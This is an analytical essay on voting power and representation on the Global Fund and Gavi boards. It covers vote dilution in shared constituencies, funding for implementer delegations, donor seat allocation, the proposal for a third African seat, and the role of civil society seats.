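Members from implementing regions also face a third demand, which the bylaws do not mention. The ten implementer constituencies need one another's votes, so they try to agree on joint positions before meetings. Apuuli told the African Constituency Bureau that these positions sometimes differed sharply from African ones, and that balancing the two was "a never-ending task". He attributed the differences to civil society and people living with the diseases, who he thought made up most of the group, though they hold only three of its ten seats. He may have been counting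 people in the room rather than votes, or including the regional seats that NGO staff and other non-officials hold.

### Burundi's quarter of one per cent

A simple division shows how thinly a shared seat spreads a vote. With one of the Global Fund's twenty votes, the United States has 5 per cent of the total. Ooms and Hammonds (2016), in *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance*, counted twenty countries in Burundi's constituency and 22 in Nigeria's:

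- Burundi: 5 per cent ÷ 20 = 0.25 per cent of all votes
- Nigeria: 5 per cent ÷ 22 = 0.23 per cent of all votes

By this count, the United States has twenty times Burundi's share of the vote, whereas the two have equal votes in the WHO's assembly. Ooms and Hammonds give Belgium's share as 1.25 per cent, but they treat Belgium as one of five equal partners in its constituency, which would make its share a fifth of one vote, or 1 per cent of the total.

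They also compared voting weight per inhabitant and found that an average Belgian had about four times the weight of an average Nigerian, compared with forty times at the World Bank. The first ratio, which makes the Global Fund look rather egalitarian, appears to come from dividing each constituency's vote by the population of the whole constituency. If each country first receives an equal share of its constituency's vote, as in the national figures above, the average Belgian has about 75 times the weight of the average Nigerian. Nigeria's share is smaller than Belgium's (a 22nd against a fifth) and, by their count, it has seventeen times as many people.

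Ooms and Hammonds themselves say that such arithmetic has "little political meaning". No country can cast a quarter of one per cent. Nigeria's health minister currently casts the whole vote for West and Central Africa, so Nigeria surely has more say than an equal division suggests, and some of its neighbours have less.

Equal division also understates how often a small country could decide its constituency's position. Suppose that Burundi's constituency decided by simple majority and that its countries voted at random, as Coleman's measures assume. A proposal would need eleven yes votes, so Burundi's vote would decide the outcome whenever exactly ten of the other nineteen countries voted yes. This happens in 92,378 of 524,288 combinations, or 17.6 per cent. The United States always decides how its own seat votes, so its chance of changing a board decision would be roughly six times Burundi's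 rather than twenty times. The gap is still large, and the estimate is generous to Burundi because it assumes that the constituency asks every country for its view and counts the answers.

Vote shares also don't reflect the influence that donors get from their money. Ooms and Hammonds imagined a motion to turn the Global Fund into a fund for health in general, supported by most of the board but opposed by the United States, France, Germany and a seat that Australia and the United Kingdom then shared. They thought the motion would win the vote and fail only because its opponents could stop contributing. They overlooked that these four seats would be enough to vote it down. Their argument works better for two or three large donors, who could not block the motion by voting but could probably stop it by threatening to leave.

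### Paying for a seat that works

In 2009 a committee of the Global Fund's board concluded that implementer members needed money to do their job properly. The fund began to offer each of the ten implementer constituencies up to $80,000 a year for meetings, travel, communication and staff, and raised the limit to $100,000 in 2014. The inspector general examined the arrangement in the Global Fund's *Review of the adequacy of the resources available to implementer constituencies* (2015). In 2014 the ten constituencies drew on three sources:

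| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Constituency funding from the Global Fund | $860,953 |
| Global Fund payments for attending board and committee meetings | $473,697 |
| Money the constituencies raised elsewhere | $682,452 |
| **Total** | **$2,017,102** |

A third of the money came from outside the Global Fund. Seven of the ten constituencies had raised such funding, and some of them worried that it would not last.

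The delegations that the inspector general's staff interviewed and surveyed generally thought the fund covered travel to meetings well enough, but they were less happy with its support for members' work with the countries they represent. They wanted help with regional consultations, working out policy positions, keeping records and preparing successors. Above all they wanted translated documents, since the board and the secretariat worked mainly in English. Between 2012 and 2014 the constituencies spent 75 per cent of their funding on travel and consultation, 21 per cent on staff and offices, and only 4 per cent on communication and training.

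Every constituency could claim up to $100,000 a year, although their costs differed widely. The inspector general's staff estimated the cost for a member to visit every capital in the region and bring delegates to one regional meeting. It was $21,867 in South East Asia and $61,276 in West and Central Africa. West and Central Africa also had the worst internet access of the seven regions, with 0.3 broadband connections per 100 people, so its countries had more need to meet in person. Divided among its 22 countries, the maximum grant came to about $4,500 each per year.

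The inspector general thought the total was about right for now but recommended dividing it by need. Constituencies would submit work plans, and staff could move unspent money to where it was most useful. At the time, the fund subtracted a constituency's unspent cash from its next grant, which discouraged saving. The inspector general also wanted someone to check a sample of the spending reports, which the secretariat collected but did not review, and warned about conflicts of interest in overseeing money that goes to the board's own members.

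The gap with donors had not closed by 2024. Morrow Sodali reported that donor constituencies typically had dedicated teams to digest the papers and draft statements, while implementer constituencies usually did not, even with the Global Fund's support. This contributed to a perception that implementers were less vocal at meetings. Members of both groups still said they could take part in decisions on a balanced footing. This is somewhat reassuring, but members may not notice the arguments they never had time to prepare.

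To address this problem, the African constituencies set up their own bureau. The African Constituency Bureau opened in May 2017 to analyse policy for the two delegations, organise discussion among their countries and help them coordinate. It also trains new members, so they can start with a briefing from people who have followed the issues for years. Its 2024 induction supplemented the Global Fund's own and covered the fund's history, a member's duties and the relations between constituencies on the board.

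A ministry with no time to read thirty documents will depend on the Bureau's summary, so the Bureau's staff can shape what African governments think is at stake, much as the secretariat does for the whole board. Who funds the Bureau also matters. In 2018 Apuuli said he would like African governments to fund its operations, which suggests that most of its money was then coming from elsewhere.

Gavi's support has been more modest. Its 2016 self-evaluation found that developing countries had less influence because of language barriers and because they lacked the resources to handle the volume of documents. By mid-2017, Gavi had appointed a special adviser for each board member from a developing country and provided interpretation between English and French at every board meeting. Lambin and colleagues confirm that Gavi still helps government members represent their constituencies. But in 2017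 its committees, which go through most proposals before the board sees them, had no interpretation and often met by teleconference. French-speaking members therefore had to take part in English while proposals were still easy to change.

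## Dividing the seats by money, need or equal halves

Staff and translated papers help members use their seats, but they do not change how many seats each group of countries holds. Boards can divide seats by financial contribution or by need, measured by the burden of disease. They can also give two sides equal numbers of seats, regardless of how many countries each side represents.

The Global Fund divides its seats equally between its two voting groups, and the donor governments' seats are divided according to how much each government contributes. Gavi gives donor and implementing governments five seats each, and its donors also divide their seats by contribution. Need plays little formal role in allocating seats on either board, although it is presumably why sub-Saharan Africa has two of the Global Fund's seven regional seats.

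### Gavi's anchor donors

Gavi's statutes fix the number of donor seats, and the donors decide who fills them. Under Gavi's 2020 procedures, each seat belongs to a cluster of governments around one "anchor donor", and the donors form these clusters according to their own principles. A Gavi spokesperson told Devex that representation depends on financial commitments for each five-year strategy period. A donor that stops giving can therefore lose its representation, even after many years of contributions.

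The country that anchors a seat does not have to occupy it. In 2025 a Swedish representative held the seat that Norway anchored, according to Gavi's *Board papers* (2025). Gavi's *Review of Decisions* (2025) sets out the arrangement from January 2026. Canada supplies the alternate in the British cluster, Australia in the German one and the Netherlands in the Norwegian one. The European Commission and France swap the posts of member and alternate every year, and Japan fills both posts for its seat.

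The procedures also let the chair invite anchor donors to closed sessions if they currently have no seat. They don't mention inviting implementing countries that have no seat, though the chair could presumably invite them too.

### How the United States lost its seat

The United States has provided 13 per cent of Gavi's funding since 2000, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025). In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said the country would give no more because Gavi had ignored vaccine safety. He offered no evidence, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. Congress appropriated $300 million for Gavi for each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but the administration withheld the money and made no pledge for 2026 to 2030. In January 2026 Devex reported that the United States was no longer on Gavi's board.

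Implementing countries gained nothing from this, because other donors filled all five seats. When contributions decide only who sits in a fixed block of seats, a donor's departure changes which rich governments vote but not the size of the block.

On 29 July 2026, before the United States had regained its seat on Gavi's board, the US health department (HHS) announced the release of all $600 million. In return, Gavi had agreed to work towards replacing vaccines that contain a mercury-based preservative that many studies have found to be safe. HHS said Gavi had already made other changes at American request, such as ending the purchase of COVID-19 vaccines for routine programmes, shrinking its Geneva staff and cutting funding for partners including the WHO.

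Some of this may have happened anyway, since Gavi was short of money and had to cut costs. But in months when it had no vote, the United States obtained a commitment on which vaccines Gavi should buy, and one vote in 27 could hardly have achieved as much. HHS acknowledged that the board still has to approve the change and that countries have to adopt the new vaccines. The implementing members can vote against it, but they know that future American money depends on progress.

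HHS said that the United States "expects to resume its place on the Gavi Board". Gavi (2026) thanked the United States for the money the next day without mentioning a seat, and on 6 August KFF still described the country as off the board. The $600 million equals about 7 per cent of the $9 billion that donors had pledged for the period, and the other donors must judge whether that is enough. All five donor seats already have an anchor. For the United States to return, a cluster must admit it, an anchor must give up its place, or the board must amend the statutes to create a sixth donor seat. Implementing governments would have reason to oppose a sixth donor seat unless they also gained one.

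### A place without a vote for new donors

Donor governments at the Global Fund can reallocate their seats once every three years, after a replenishment, but adding a seat for a new donor would upset the balance between the voting groups. The board faced this problem in November 2017, as Garmaise reported in *Non-voting seat for new public donors created on Global Fund Board*.

Seven governments that had given or pledged money then had no place in the donor constituencies: China, India, Kuwait, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Together they had contributed about $504 million by 2016, including $317 million from Russia. The board gave public donors outside the voting constituencies a non-voting seat that it had kept for a Swiss citizen living in Switzerland. To qualify, a donor had to have pledged at least $10 million for the current round. Five of the seven qualified at once,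 but Kuwait had pledged only $5.5 million and Russia had not yet named a figure.

The donor group also proposed guaranteeing new donor governments a place in an existing donor constituency with a vote if they gave at least $50 million in one round and pledged as much for the next. If no like-minded constituency would accept a new donor, it would join the one contributing least. The board did not endorse this proposal in 2017, but it asked for a revised process that would move newer donors into voting constituencies once they had pledged enough in two consecutive rounds.

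South Korea has since made that move. The board papers listed raising more money as an aim of the reform, so the offer of a voice was partly a way to attract funds. The reform gave no government a new vote, because a donor that moves up only joins others in sharing an existing one.

### The case for a third African seat

African governments have asked for a new vote, and their argument rests on need. Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues (2025), in *It is time to increase Africa's governmental representation on the governing board*, make the case at most length. It has roughly these steps:

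1. People whom a policy affects should have a chance to shape it, so a board may fairly allot seats by who is most affected or who needs most.
2. Africa comes first on both measures. The two African constituencies received 71 per cent of the Global Fund's allocations in 2023, and they account for 95 per cent of the world's malaria deaths, 60 per cent of HIV deaths and 33 per cent of tuberculosis deaths.
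3. These constituencies cover 47 countries (46 by other counts) but hold two of the twenty votes, or 10 per cent.
4. Health programmes work better and last longer when national governments own them, and more African votes would strengthen that ownership.
5. The board should therefore add at least one voting seat for African governments.

The figures support the second step strongly for malaria and HIV but much less for tuberculosis, because two-thirds of tuberculosis deaths occur elsewhere. Deaths are also a better measure than allocations, because the board approves how the fund divides its money and a region's share of grants therefore partly reflects earlier board decisions.

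Applied strictly, the first step would justify far more than one extra seat. If the seven regional seats were divided in proportion to allocations, Africa would have five and could block any ordinary motion on its own. The other five regions, which now have one seat each, would share two. Each African seat currently represents about 35 per cent of allocations, while each of the others represents about 6 per cent on average. One extra seat would narrow that gap only slightly. Garrett Wallace Brown, who led the research, presents it as a start in the University of Leeds' *Stronger African voice needed on global health bodies, research finds*.

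The fourth step is the weakest part of the argument. The evidence that Nalugala and colleagues cite for ownership concerns how countries plan, finance and run programmes, not who votes in Geneva. They point out that only 57 per cent of funding for 2023 to 2025 passes through African public financial systems. A government that wants to manage its own grant has good reason to object to this, but a third African vote might or might not change it. Brown told the university that more representation "will lead to" better programmes, which is more than this evidence supports. Supporting Health Initiatives, the Johannesburg organisation that commissioned the underlying research, campaigns for wider African representation, and its co-executive director is one of the paper's authors.

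A better argument, to my mind's eye at least as a matter of daily board work, concerns the size of the constituencies.

In a statement, the African Constituencies compare South Africa with South Sudan, which share one board member with twenty other countries. South Africa has about seven million people living with HIV and an industry that can make medicines, so it wants the Global Fund to buy from local producers. South Sudan has a population of eleven million and no such industry. Only UN agencies have managed its grants, and its priority is to build systems that the fund will trust with money. Their shared member has to speak for both when the board discusses how to shape the market for medicines.

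A third seat would cut the average African constituency from about 23 countries to about 16. That would make consultation easier, but countries as different as South Africa and South Sudan could still share a seat. Grouping countries by circumstances instead of geography would address those differences more directly, and Gavi considered something like it. Abdi told the Gavi board in December 2025 that implementing countries clearly preferred their regional seats to seats based on "programme segments", the categories Gavi uses for its programmes.

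Those countries did get a representative on the subcommittee that recruits unaffiliated members. Helping to choose so large a block could matter as much as having another seat.

### Two attempts that never reached a vote

African members first raised the idea of another seat on the Global Fund board in 2014. According to Nalugala and colleagues, the board soon dropped it and asked them to explain their position better and bring evidence. The second attempt ran from October 2023 to July 2024, outside formal board discussions, and nobody tabled a proposal. Donors and civil society constituencies in particular were lukewarm.

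The opponents argued mainly that another African seat would disturb the balance of the board, and that the African constituencies should first make better use of the seats they had, with a stronger African Constituency Bureau to support them. Many members also did not want to reopen the board's structure shortly before asking donors for money.

Nalugala and colleagues answer the second objection well by pointing out that the board can both strengthen the Bureau and add a seat. They think donors resist because they want to keep control of the money and the agenda, and international NGOs because they care about who receives the grants. This is plausible, but it is the proponents' account of their opponents' motives. A civil society member might resist simply because they doubt that governments speak for the people most at risk.

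The objection about timing was reasonable in early 2024 but is weaker now, because the latest replenishment closed in February 2026 and the next should not come until about 2028. If members still say the timing is wrong, they probably object to the seat itself.

Some critics also say that Africa already has more than two voices, because Africans speak through the civil society and community seats and the Eastern Mediterranean seat includes North Africa. The African Constituencies reply that an NGO cannot represent a government, which is legally responsible for its people's health. They add that North Africa has different epidemics and that it would be odd for Middle Eastern countries to represent Africa. Both replies are fair on the question of government representation, but they don't settle whether the extra vote should go to governments.

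### What a third vote would change

The effect on voting depends on whether the board adds a seat or takes one from another implementer constituency. The figures below assume that everyone attends and that a decision still needs a two-thirds majority in each group.

| Implementer group | Votes to carry | Votes to block | African votes | Allies Africa needs to block | Allies Africa needs to carry |
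|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today: 10 members | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| One African seat added: 11 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Two added: 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Three added: 13 | 9 | 5 | 5 | none | 4 |
| One transferred: 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Two transferred: 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 | none | 3 |

One more African seat would leave the blocking minority at four votes. The African members would need one ally instead of two to block a motion, but they would still need five allies to pass one in their group. When both African members voted against the strategy framework in July 2021, they were two votes short of blocking it, and a third African vote would still have left them one short.

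Adding a seat would also make it slightly harder to pass anything, because eight out of eleven is a larger share than seven out of ten. If members voted by coin toss, as in Coleman's measures, the implementer group would approve 11.3 per cent of motions instead of 17.2 per cent. An extra seat would help African governments mainly by protecting them from bad policies, and would do less to get them the larger and better-designed grants they also want.

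A transfer would serve them better, since they would need only four allies to win a vote in the group, but another constituency would have to lose its seat. If one of the three NGO and community seats went, the remaining two would need two allies to block a motion instead of one. Civil society may have had that risk in mind in 2023 and 2024. Either change requires a bylaw amendment, which the three NGO and community members could defeat with one region's support.

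### Why equal halves are hard to alter

The Global Fund's designers wanted equality between those who give most of the money and those who run the programmes, according to *The Global Fund Board* by the DCNGO Delegation, one of the board's NGO delegations. The two halves have equal votes, but by Ooms and Hammonds' count, one includes about 20 high-income countries and the other about 170 low- and middle-income countries.

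Formally, donors would lose no voting power if the implementer group grew to eleven, because four donor members could still block any motion under the double majority. The existing implementers would lose some weight, with each one's share of the group's votes falling from a tenth to an eleventh.

Donors still have reasons to care about the total. If the board ever replaced the double majority with a single count, as Rivers proposed, eleven seats against ten would become an advantage. A new seat for Africa could also lead others to ask for seats. Governments that had waited outside the donor constituencies since 2017 could ask why the board had added a seat for a recipient but not for them, and a region with a heavy tuberculosis burden could cite its own share of deaths.

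One compromise is to add a seat to each side. The four donor governments with their own seats could still block a decision together, and Africa would need one ally to do the same. But by the coin-toss measure, the share of motions that pass both groups would fall from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent, and the board would have to seek agreement among 22 voting members. In 2017 the board expected a broader review of its size, structure and voting rules, but the number of votes has not changed since.

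Parity also requires every country to belong to one side, but a country's circumstances can change. Ooms and Hammonds observed in 2016 that Brazil and China remained on the recipient side, along with other countries that had stopped applying for grants or no longer qualified for them. They do not explain why, but one possible reason is that the board groups implementing countries by region, so a country that grows richer keeps its place unless someone moves it. To join the donors, it has to give enough money and find a constituency willing to share a vote.

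China had little to gain from that, because its pledge of $18 million for 2017 to 2019 was enough only for the new non-voting seat. The donor group had proposed a minimum of $50 million per round for a guaranteed share in a vote. India was then both a donor, with a pledge of $20 million, and a recipient, so neither label described it fully. Moving such countries would also leave the number of votes on each side unchanged. A region that lost a large member would keep its single vote, and its smaller countries would have one fewer powerful neighbour to compete with for the seat.

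## Seats for civil society and affected communities

The delegations of developed-country NGOs, developing-country NGOs and communities living with the diseases hold three of the ten votes in the Global Fund's implementer group, and no government appoints their members. The Global Fund's *Civil Society* defines "civil society" as everyone with a stake in the fund's work who is neither a government body nor a company, so the term covers all three delegations.

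### Why a health ministry cannot speak for everyone

HIV is especially common among sex workers, people who inject drugs and men who have sex with men, and the law in many countries treats them as criminals. A minister from such a country is unlikely to argue for them in Geneva. Enama (2024), the alternate board member for the communities' delegation, writes in *Envisioning an ideal world with "Community at the Center"* that the delegation has 25 members, some from these groups. Members told him that the Global Fund should penalise governments that keep violating their rights.

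In principle these groups can make their case at home, because NGOs and communities sit on the national coordinating committees that write funding requests. Oberth compared civil society's priorities in eight African countries with their countries' funding requests. The requests included 68 per cent of the priorities concerning the groups most at risk, but only 15 per cent of those on male circumcision. Civil society had more influence where people felt free to speak and organise. Eight countries are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern suggests that a seat on an international board matters most to people whose own government silences them.

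Unlike government representatives, these members cannot commit public money or change a law, and no electorate chose them. An NGO member speaks for the organisations that took part in the selection rather than for a whole population, as a minister formally does.

### A vote won in 2004

The Global Fund's communities delegation at first took part in all board discussions but had no vote (Rivers, *Board Decisions Regarding Governance*, 2004). On 30 June 2004 the board gave it a vote, placed in the voting group of developing countries and NGOs (Global Fund, *Voting Rights for Communities*, 2004). That group then had ten members and the donor group had nine. The board said it would add a "balancing donor seat" once a new donor brought enough money, and by 2007 it had added it.

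The two halves were therefore unequal for a time, but donors kept their power to block motions, which took four of their nine members. African governments could cite this precedent when other members object that a new seat would upset the balance.

Before the Global Fund opened, a worldwide consultation of NGOs recommended that they hold at least 30 per cent of the board, with full voting rights. They began with two of the eighteen votes (11 per cent) and now have three (15 per cent). *An Evolving Partnership* (2007), the fund's history, nevertheless describes the recommendations as adopted.

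According to that history, newcomers to the communities' delegation at the time joined a support delegation of 10 to 20 members, picked by a committee of sitting delegates and representatives of the two NGO delegations. The ten core delegates came from this pool. The board member had to be living with HIV, come from the global South and have served 18 months as alternate, and could serve only one 18-month term. These rules produced members who knew the fund well, but they also let the delegation choose its own successors. At the board's 55th meeting, the Global Fund listed a board member from Global Action for Trans Equality and an alternate from a network of young people living with HIV.

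The three delegations meet before board meetings to agree on priorities, as the Developed Country NGO Delegation (2024) acknowledged after the April 2024 meeting. They also work with the governments in their voting group. According to the Developed Country NGO Delegation's *How We Began*, the developing-country NGOs proposed in 2010 that all ten implementer constituencies organise as a caucus, and they have chaired or co-chaired it four times. The caucus now prepares joint positions for seven groups of governments.

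### Gavi's single seat

Gavi gives civil society one of its 27 votes. According to Lambin and colleagues, that vote represents more than 4,000 organisations from both rich and poor countries. Affected communities have no seat of their own. One reason may be that most of the people Gavi serves are infants, whose parents have no lifelong illness to organise around.

Gavi's partners created a formal civil society constituency only in 2010, a decade after Gavi's founding, along with a post to handle its communications. In *Beyond Consultation*, Gartner (2010) argues that a delegation serves a civil society seat much better than one person does. The delegates can make policy decisions together, train future members and restrain a representative who ignores them.

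The constituency's administrative host used to be a northern organisation and is now Amref, a health charity based in Nairobi. A Gavi official told Lambin and colleagues that it was "high time that we changed some of the dynamics". The move probably gives African organisations more say over what the constituency discusses, but the constituency's board member still has one vote and needs the support of nine other members to block a motion.

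### How other health partnerships divide their seats

Gavi is at the low end for civil society and community representation, even among similar bodies. In *Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health*, Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée (2018) used the websites of 18 partnerships, including both funds, to classify 274 board members by their current or most recent employer in October and November 2017. Only 31 came from NGOs or affected communities. Of those, 24 worked for NGOs, mostly international ones, and seven represented patients or communities. Four partnerships had no board members from either group.

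The table sets their averages beside the two funds' present votes.

| Members | Average of 18 partnerships, 2017 | Global Fund, 2026 | Gavi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 23.7% | 5% | 7.4% |
| Academia and research | 14.9% | none | 3.7% |
| International organisations | 14.2% | none | 11.1% |
| Donor governments | 11.8% | 40% | 18.5% |
| NGOs and affected communities | 10.3% | 15% | 3.7% |
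| Recipient countries | 9.6% | 35% | 18.5% |
| Foundations | 7.9% | 5% | 3.7% |
| Others | 7.7% | none | 33.3% (unaffiliated members) |

Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée stress that companies had more than twice as many seats as civil society. That gap comes largely from partnerships that develop drugs and vaccines, and at the Global Fund civil society has more seats than companies. They probably also counted some independent members as private sector because of their last job. For poorer states, the more striking figure is their own average share of seats, 9.6 per cent, which is slightly below that of NGOs.

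The study also recorded what the partnerships expect of civil society. Fifteen said it carries out programmes in countries, but only eight mentioned any influence on global decisions and only five mentioned a watchdog role. As Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée point out, seats and self-descriptions cannot show whether the members change anything, so judging their influence takes evidence about particular decisions.

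### What the delegations won and failed to win

NGO board members and activists had an early success when they asked the Global Fund to publish the board's working papers. The board responded with a policy that lists ten categories of documents it routinely makes public. Gómez and Atun report this, citing a study by the International Center for Research on Women. The request was fairly easy to grant because it took no money or authority from other members.

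The Global Fund had at first only issued guidelines on who should sit on national coordinating committees, and some countries kept out civil society, particularly people living with the diseases. At two board meetings in 2004 and 2005, the civil society and community delegations pressed for stricter rules. The board turned the guidelines into requirements, so from the fifth funding round onwards, countries had to include the groups they had excluded to be eligible for money.

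The evidence for this success comes from *An Evolving Partnership*, in which the fund celebrates its work with civil society. Donors also wanted the change, so the delegations may have had little persuading to do. Still, the motion needed seven votes from the implementer group, where governments had reason to resist it, and the three delegations could supply almost half of them.

Civil society has also helped countries get money. The DCNGO Delegation says it and others campaigned in 2017 and 2018 for an exception for countries in crisis that did not qualify for grants. The board agreed and approved funding for Venezuela's health crisis.

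The communities' delegation has had less success in getting grants to bypass governments. Some grants already pay for monitoring by community groups, but in November 2024 the delegation's members were still asking for grants that go directly to organisations run by the people most at risk. This money would not pass through the coordinating committees or the main grant recipients, which are often government bodies. Even if every donor supported the change, it would need votes from at least four of the seven regions, whose governments would be giving up control over the money.

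Protest from outside the board has limits too. In November 2004, AIDS activists condemned an American effort to delay new grants, but the fund agreed to a five-month delay (The Advocate, 2004). Congress was then cutting the US contribution for the following year by almost $200 million, which must have influenced the fund more than the protests did.

### Allies of governments and a check on them

Whether these seats help poorer states depends on which members vote together. The table covers the case where all ten members of the implementer group attend and the three delegations vote together. The last row shows what would happen if the group consisted only of the seven regions.

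| Position of the three delegations | Regions needed to carry the group | Regions needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| For the motion | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Against the motion | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| No such seats in the group | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The seats for civil society and affected communities can strengthen poorer states against donors or weaken them, depending on how the delegations vote. If donors propose a cut to malaria grants and the delegations oppose it, only one region has to object to block the cut. Without the delegations, three would have to. But if donors propose to penalise governments that imprison gay men and the delegations agree, four regions have to object to block the proposal, instead of three.

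The delegations cannot block a motion on their own. A Global Fund official told Lambin and colleagues that civil society organisations often ask for more power on the board, including a veto. If the delegations formed their own voting group under the two-thirds rule, two of its three members could block a motion. Two unelected people would then have as much power to stop a decision as four governments have now.

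This arithmetic helps to explain why civil society members doubted the case for another African government seat in 2023 and 2024. With an eleventh member in the group, the three delegations would need five of eight government votes, instead of four of seven, to pass a policy of their own. African governments would also find it easier to block a policy such as direct grants to community groups.

The delegations had a principled reason to hesitate if they saw governments as the main obstacle to reaching people at risk. They also had a selfish reason, because their share of the group's votes would fall from 30 to 27 per cent. It is unclear which reason mattered more. In November 2024, a member of the communities' delegation from Thailand told Enama that "country ownership" should not mean that the government decides. African governments had used the same phrase to argue for more government votes.

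The Thai member has a point, because another minister on the board would not necessarily give a sex worker in that minister's country any more say. But this does not answer the complaint that African governments have too few votes compared with other governments. Adding one African seat and one civil society seat would not resolve the dispute either. African governments would gain only smaller constituencies, because in a group of twelve their members would still need as many allies to carry or block a motion as they do today.

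### Unelected members who receive grants

Critics of such seats often ask who elected the NGOs. Gartner replies that some governments on international boards did not win fair elections either, and that the poorest people often have little say through their governments. He adds that an NGO depends on its credibility, so damage to its reputation is a serious penalty. But the comparison with governments shows only that both have weak mandates. Bruen, Brugha and colleagues (2014) observe in *A concept in flux* that NGOs answer to their donors as well as to the communities they work with. The two may want different things, so reputation is also an uncertain check on NGOs.

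The International Labour Organization (ILO), which has given trade unions and employers votes alongside governments since 1919, has a better safeguard. Governments must choose these delegates from the most representative organisations in their countries, and the ILO's conference can refuse a delegate whose selection broke the rules. A similar outside review would suit the communities' seat, because sitting delegates have had so much say in choosing newcomers.

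Professional NGOs from rich countries may also crowd out everyone else. Lambin and colleagues found that smaller organisations from the global South were less able to take part in the funds' work. Gartner argues that excluding civil society would leave southern groups with even less voice. Reserved seats are a more practical answer, and at the Global Fund they limit NGOs from developed countries to one of the three votes. But they cannot ensure that a member is close to the people affected, because anyone who can get through thirty board documents in English is likely to be a professional, wherever they come from. The fund has tried to help by giving members more time to review documents.

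The conflict of interest is harder to remove, because many NGOs run programmes with the Global Fund's money. The fund has good reason to use them, because at the end of 2006, 83 per cent of the civil society organisations that managed its grants directly had one of the top two performance ratings. But Lambin and colleagues cite evidence from Peru that NGOs on the coordinating committee became less able to hold the government to its agreements once they were responsible for programmes.

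Implementing governments also vote on money they receive, so this conflict of interest is not a reason to exclude only NGOs. It may affect NGOs more, because a government has tax revenue while a small organisation may depend on a single grant. Members can stay out of decisions about their own grants, but the conflict remains in wider decisions, such as whether to fund community groups directly, because the groups that ask for this funding would be among those that receive it.

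Fundraising creates a similar problem. The director of GFAN, the network that campaigns for the Global Fund, also sits in the developed-country NGO delegation in a personal capacity. Someone in that position has to persuade donor governments that the fund deserves more money while helping to tell its board where it is failing.

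## Evidence on whether implementing countries change decisions

Implementing countries can block an ordinary motion at the Global Fund and can make Gavi's board discuss any topic they choose. Having these powers does not prove that they have ever changed a decision. A member could attend every meeting, speak on every item and always vote with the majority without changing what the donors and staff had planned.

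### Four tests of influence

Influence means a decision came out differently because a member wanted it to. This could happen in at least four ways on the two boards, and each takes different evidence to prove.

| Test | Evidence needed | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a proposal | Who wanted it, who objected, and why its backers gave up | The backers may have run out of money or changed their minds |
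| Putting an item on the agenda | Who raised it first, and whether the board then decided anything | The board may discuss it politely and move on |
| Changing a text | Drafts from before and after the objection | A donor may have asked for the same change |
| Winning against donor wishes | What donors wanted beforehand, how members voted, and whether the money followed | Donors may have cared little, or disagreed among themselves |

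Implementing countries can get an item discussed fairly easily. Winning a decision that donors oppose is much harder, and it is the most direct evidence that weaker states can change decisions strong ones care about. Blocking a proposal can be equally strong evidence if the donors really wanted it.

### Why consensus hides the answer

Counting lost votes shows very little about implementing countries' influence on a board that tries to agree before voting. Suppose the Global Fund's secretariat wants tougher conditions on grants, hears in committee that the implementing countries will vote against them, and rewrites the proposal. The board then approves the new version unanimously. The implementing countries have changed the decision, but the voting record looks the same as if they had never objected, or had objected and given up.

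Minutes are only slightly better evidence. The Global Fund's *54th Board Meeting* (2026), the official report of the February meeting, attributes most remarks to "some constituencies" or "several Board members". It lists four decisions, three of them unanimous. The fund also published the constituencies' written statements, which are more useful because each one identifies the constituency that wrote it. But a delegation that has already lost an argument in committee may write only that it supports the proposal.

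Successive drafts of board papers would be the best evidence of whether implementing countries change decisions. One of the main papers at that meeting was in its second revision when the board voted on it, and the secretariat had consulted the committee that oversees strategy before the vote. An outsider would need the earlier versions and the names of the people who commented on them to work out who had changed what. Interviews can provide some of this information because people remember who gave way, though they probably remember best the times they got what they wanted.

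### Counting seats

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by counting seats. *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance* (Shipton, 2025) identified, from 265 candidates, 73 active partnerships with both public and private board members. In 2024 these boards had 1,001 seats, shared among 630 governments, organisations and individuals. Shipton could assign 811 of the seats to a country income group, leaving out bodies such as international organisations and industry associations. Of these 811 seats, 69 per cent belonged to high-income countries and 3 per cent to low-income countries. Governments of high-income countries held 170 seats, and all other governments held 116.

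The United States sat on 20 of the 73 boards and the Gates Foundation on 19, compared with nine for India and seven for Kenya. Most poorer states with any seat were on one or two boards. An American official who joins one of these boards can probably ask a colleague how a similar argument went on another board.

Shipton uses the share of seats to measure influence over decisions, and concludes that poorer countries lost influence as decisions moved from the World Health Organization to partnerships. The figures show that poorer countries are often absent, and an absent country passes none of the four tests. But seat shares don't reflect voting rules, under which four regional members can block a motion at the Global Fund but five implementing governments cannot block one at Gavi.

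The comparison with the WHO is also less clear than it seems. Bruen and colleagues point out that although its member states have equal votes, a few powerful ones have still steered it through informal channels, and earmarked money has distorted its plans.

### What people around the boards report

Lambin and colleagues compared the Global Fund and Gavi with the Global Financing Facility, a World Bank-hosted fund for the health of women, children and adolescents. They read documents and, between June 2022 and February 2023, interviewed eight current or former fund officials and seven experts. They judged the funds against principles that donors and recipients had agreed in Paris in 2005 and Busan in 2011, such as that developing countries should set their own priorities. The funds did well on expertise and attention to results but fell short on democracy and fairness, largely because their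 boards gave so much influence to financiers and other northern partners.

Part of this argument rests on voting rules, which the paper describes unreliably. It undercounts the recipient seats at the Global Fund and says that contentious decisions there need "full consensus", which would let a single member block anything. The bylaws actually require two-thirds of each voting group. The paper is right that voting in two groups lets donors veto what recipients want, but it doesn't weigh the implementer group's identical veto over donors. For Gavi, the paper overstates the recipients' share, which is five of the 27 votes rather than a quarter of the board.

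The interviews are better evidence. A Global Fund official and an outside expert both told Lambin and colleagues that northern donors were "still calling the shots", a notable admission from the official. The Global Fund and Gavi still seem generous compared with the Global Financing Facility, which the paper also describes. A recipient country can vote there only if it puts its own money into the facility's priorities, and other recipients only advise.

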